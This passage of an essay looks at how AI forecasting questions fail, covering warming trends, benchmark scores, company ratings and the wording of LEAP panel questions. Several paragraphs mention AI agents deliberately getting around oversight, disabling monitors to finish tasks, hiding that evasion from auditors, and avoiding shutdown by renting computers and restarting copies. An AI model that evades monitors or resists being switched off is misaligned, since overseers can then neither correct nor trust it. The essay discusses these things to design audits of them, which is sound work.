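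The choice of starting year explains part of the slowdown. The trend was 0.14°C per decade if the 15 years began in 1996 instead of 1998. Measurement problems explain another part. Scientists were getting more of their ocean temperatures from buoys, which give slightly lower readings than ships do, so the ocean seemed to be warming less than it was. They also had few readings from the Arctic, which was warming fastest. After the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration corrected for the buoys in 2015, its warming trend for the early 21st century was about the same as for the second half of the 20th.

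Some scientists still think surface warming did slow for a while, largely because strong Pacific winds drove heat into the ocean. If so, the heat had only moved. The ocean kept warming and sea levels kept rising throughout. Then 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new record for surface temperature, and every year from 2015 to 2025 was hotter than 1998.

If a climate sceptic had bet someone in 1999 that 2008 would not be hotter than 1998, the sceptic would have won, because 2008 was cooler. Suppose the loser had been 90% sure that greenhouse gases were steadily warming the planet, and had given a hotter 2008 a 90% chance if that was true and a 10% chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, losing the bet would have cut their confidence from 90% to 50%. A more careful bettor would have noticed that 1998 was exceptionally hot, and given a hotter 2008 only a 60% chance even with steady warming. With the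 other numbers unchanged, that bettor's confidence would have fallen only to 80%.

Both bettors would have moved away from the truth, but the first would have moved four times as far because of a mistake about what the theory predicted. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Chris Hope's winning bet compared 2015 with 2008, which was unusually cold because of La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño.

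A bet on averages, like Annan's, would have been safer, since the 2000s as a whole were clearly hotter than the 1990s. A set of bets that included sea level and ocean heat would also have been safer, because the believer would have lost one and won the others. The starting point matters in AI bets too. An ordinary year will look like a stall if people set the baseline just after a breakthrough has doubled a score, or like a takeoff if they set it just before.

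### Test scores and real work

RE-Bench, one of the tests in the AI Digest's survey, contains seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making code run faster on an AI chip. A score of 0 means the AI has not improved on the code it was given, and a score of 1 matches the level human experts reached. At the end of 2025, AI scored 1.13 on the five problems it attempted, which is above the experts' level.

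AI may well automate AI research, but a high score on RE-Bench does not establish that it will, or that it can already do an AI researcher's job. Epoch AI warns against concluding that it already can, because the benchmark's problems are unusually clean. They give quick feedback and involve few tasks at once, whereas researchers at an AI company may work with millions of lines of code. Some forecasters also seem not to have looked closely at what the score meant. Epoch AI estimated that the highest possible score was about 1.82, but a few people predicted higher ones.

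Scores can also rise because companies practise for a test. In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix 500 bugs in real software, and Epoch AI writes that some people's job is to improve their company's score on it. Their work may make the model better at programming in general, or mostly at problems like those 500. In Prentice's terms, the score is a poor surrogate to the extent that practice raises it without improving the ability people care about.

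The same test could mislead in the other direction. Between 5% and 10% of its problems are probably faulty, and when Epoch AI analyzed the test, the models it had run had solved only 87% of the problems between them. Someone who bet that AI would reach 95% could have lost because of the faulty problems, and onlookers might have thought that AI progress had stalled.

*AI 2027* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree about this too, and Epoch AI calls it a crucial difference between them. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, while Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. Both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still not change their estimates of when AGI will arrive.

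They would learn more by asking how scores relate to work, such as whether a software company that adopts the highest-scoring model will finish a fixed list of projects with half as many programmers. This would be expensive to test, and they would have to agree on the projects. But if they disagree about whether high scores lead to results like this, at least one of them should expect to learn something.

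Commercial measures can help, but they have limits too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than even the AI Digest's optimistic readers had forecast, which counts against his claim about usefulness. Still, revenue measures what customers will pay for, and they may pay billions for an assistant that could never run a laboratory.

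### Measures that developers control

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, meaning how well its models could change people's beliefs, from medium to high during 2025. The median participant gave this a 40% chance. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it rated, so the question had no answer. The rating therefore couldn't show whether OpenAI's models became much more persuasive that year.

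OpenAI had no duty to keep a category because some forecasters were using it, and a company may have good reasons to revise its safety rules. So people who want to settle an argument shouldn't rely on one company's rating unless they have agreed in advance on a substitute, such as an outside test that would decide the question if the rating disappeared.

Companies also choose what to report. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company's next model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, a 75% chance that the company will announce it. The chance of an announcement is then 60%. If the company announces nothing, there is still a 50% chance that the model has the ability.

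Forecasters can also overestimate this problem. Many participants in the survey expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, because such scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason their forecasts were too low. A company may be proud of a high score even if it worries other people. Forecasting a published score therefore requires guessing both what the technology can do and what the company will publish, and when the forecast is wrong, the forecaster may not know which guess was mistaken.

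### Events that the wording leaves out

In its ninth wave, in spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models closed to all foreign nationals.

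The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the order didn't count because it came after the models' release, and the question was about restricting a release. The institute was right to apply the rule it had written. But many people would use such a question to judge whether governments are willing to intervene against a powerful AI system, and anyone who looked only at the official answer would have missed an obvious example.

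The order is also evidence about who understood the subject. Panellists who expected a long wait had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may release it. The order fits their reasoning well. Yet someone who had expected early government action could also claim to have been right. The two groups might have disagreed about little except when governments would step in.

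With broader wording, the June order would have counted, but so would trivial cases, such as a ban on one app in government offices. One remedy is to ask both a narrow question and a broad one. Another is to have each forecaster describe a few borderline events in advance and say how much each event would change their mind. They would then know how much the June order should change their minds, even though it didn't resolve the question.

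The 2023 study's best crux, on dangerous autonomous capabilities, may also be ambiguously worded. On a loose reading, an AI could avoid being switched off "in the wild" by renting computers from several companies and restarting its copies whenever somebody deleted one. A stricter reading would require it to break into well-defended data centres and keep running there, which is much harder and more alarming.

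### Questions that a panel settles

Some questions are too broad for any statistic to answer, so researchers have a group of people judge the outcome. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked panellists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute's report originally presented this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

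Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. Another contributor, titotal, showed why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The expert's overall probability that "rapid" will be the most common answer is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

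LEAP instead asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". Suppose the expert, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, thinks that 85% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it otherwise. The researchers scored forecasts by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of those two shares, weighted by their chances, which is 35%. If they had scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. So an expert whose belief about rapid progress stays at 23% could correctly answer 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring method.

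Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The descriptions alone took more than three pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Nobody can now tell which question each panellist was answering. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the design. He said the researchers want to reward accurate forecasts, which they can do only if something settles the question, and that he trusts the panel's collective judgement more than that of one stubborn member. He added that the report's main findings rested on several kinds of evidence, and that this was one question out of 18. These are reasonable points, but titotal replied that you can't tell from a single answer what a panellist thinks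 about AI and what they think about the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think that panellists answer at random.

titotal's remedy is to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, which nobody can score, and then to ask scorable questions about what the panel will say. Researchers would learn what people believe from the first answer and how well they forecast from the others.

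Letting a panel decide is also a problem if its members include the people whose beliefs about AI risk the answer is supposed to change, because they can vote according to their existing views. A sceptic who thinks the progress of the past five years was overrated will choose "slow" in 2030, and other sceptics can then cite the vote as evidence.

### When capability and danger separate

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would leave out much of what makes it dangerous. If a test shows that a model can help make a biological weapon, the company may add safeguards, which may reduce the danger without lowering the score. If a company releases a model for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards, and the danger rises although the score hasn't changed.

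Counting disasters can mislead too, because AI doesn't have to be very capable to cause one. When LEAP asked about a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A mediocre system that somebody trusted too much could cause such an error. A person who thinks AI is overrated might therefore expect this kind of disaster as confidently as someone who fears that AI will escape human control.

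The forecasts are consistent with this. The median superforecaster gave such an event a 70% chance by 2050, eight percentage points more than the median expert, although superforecasters have usually been less worried about extinction. If the disaster happens, both groups can say they expected it.

Crime statistics have a similar weakness. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median LEAP expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses could double again and still fit the slow scenario, so a question about whether they will double would provide very little information about which scenario the world is in, even though a doubling would make a dramatic headline.

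### Choosing a better question

Five tests would catch most of these failures. Both sides should state their conditional forecasts beforehand, and both answers to the question should be plausible. Someone should have argued that the answer is linked to serious harm. Nobody with an interest in the result should control the result, and the question should be one of several.

A poor question to propose today would be whether a leading AI company will announce by the end of 2027 that its model has beaten human experts on a new test of AI research. A better one would be whether AI agents will deliberately get around human oversight more often in 2028 than in 2027. Outside auditors would answer it by examining random samples of real work from three leading companies, using the same definitions in both years.

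If both sides write down conditional forecasts, the first question fails at once, because people like Lifland and Erdil would both expect a yes and wouldn't change their minds much after it. On the second question, suppose a worried person who puts the long-run risk at 25% gives a rise in evasion a 40% chance, and would go to 31% after a rise and 21% otherwise. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives a rise a 20% chance, and would go to 2% after one and 0.75% otherwise. These figures are invented, but they are consistent, since each person's conditional forecasts average to their current estimate. The sceptic expects the worried person to come down by two percentage points on average, while the worried person expects the sceptic to go up by a quarter of a point. By the standards of the 2023 study, the second question is fairly good.

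The announcement is also close to certain, since AI had already passed the experts' level on RE-Bench by 2025. The rate of evasion could plausibly rise or fall, since more capable agents may find more ways around their monitors, but companies may also get better at training them not to try.

The second question also has the stronger case for a link to harm. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve systems that people fail to correct or switch off, so it matters whether training is making such failures more or less likely. A sceptic can answer that disabling a monitor to finish a programming task is very different from killing someone. Both sides should debate this fair objection before the audit. Similarly, Weir and Taylor report that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence requires a drug company that relies on a surrogate to supply evidence for the link to patients'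 health and explore how uncertain it is.

Control is the hardest test to pass. In the first question, the company can choose the test, the model and the date of the announcement. In the second, auditors choose the samples, but companies still decide whether to let them in. The terms should specify what happens if a company withdraws. For example, the auditors could compare only the companies that remain in both years. The auditors must also guard against a surrogate paradox, in which agents evade oversight as often as before but hide it better. They could plant some known violations in the records and check what share of them their methods detect. If that share fell between 2027 and 2028, a lower count would not be good evidence that agents were evading oversight less often.

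More questions about test scores would add little to the first one. Epoch AI notes that results on the survey's five tests rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Adding different questions would help the audit more. Many of the sceptics in 2023 cared more about lethal technology, so they would want a second question on that, such as how cheaply a small group could make a dangerous pathogen. A third could test whether governments can detect and stop a runaway system in a realistic exercise. The worried person could then be right about evasion and still have to explain why the exercise went well.
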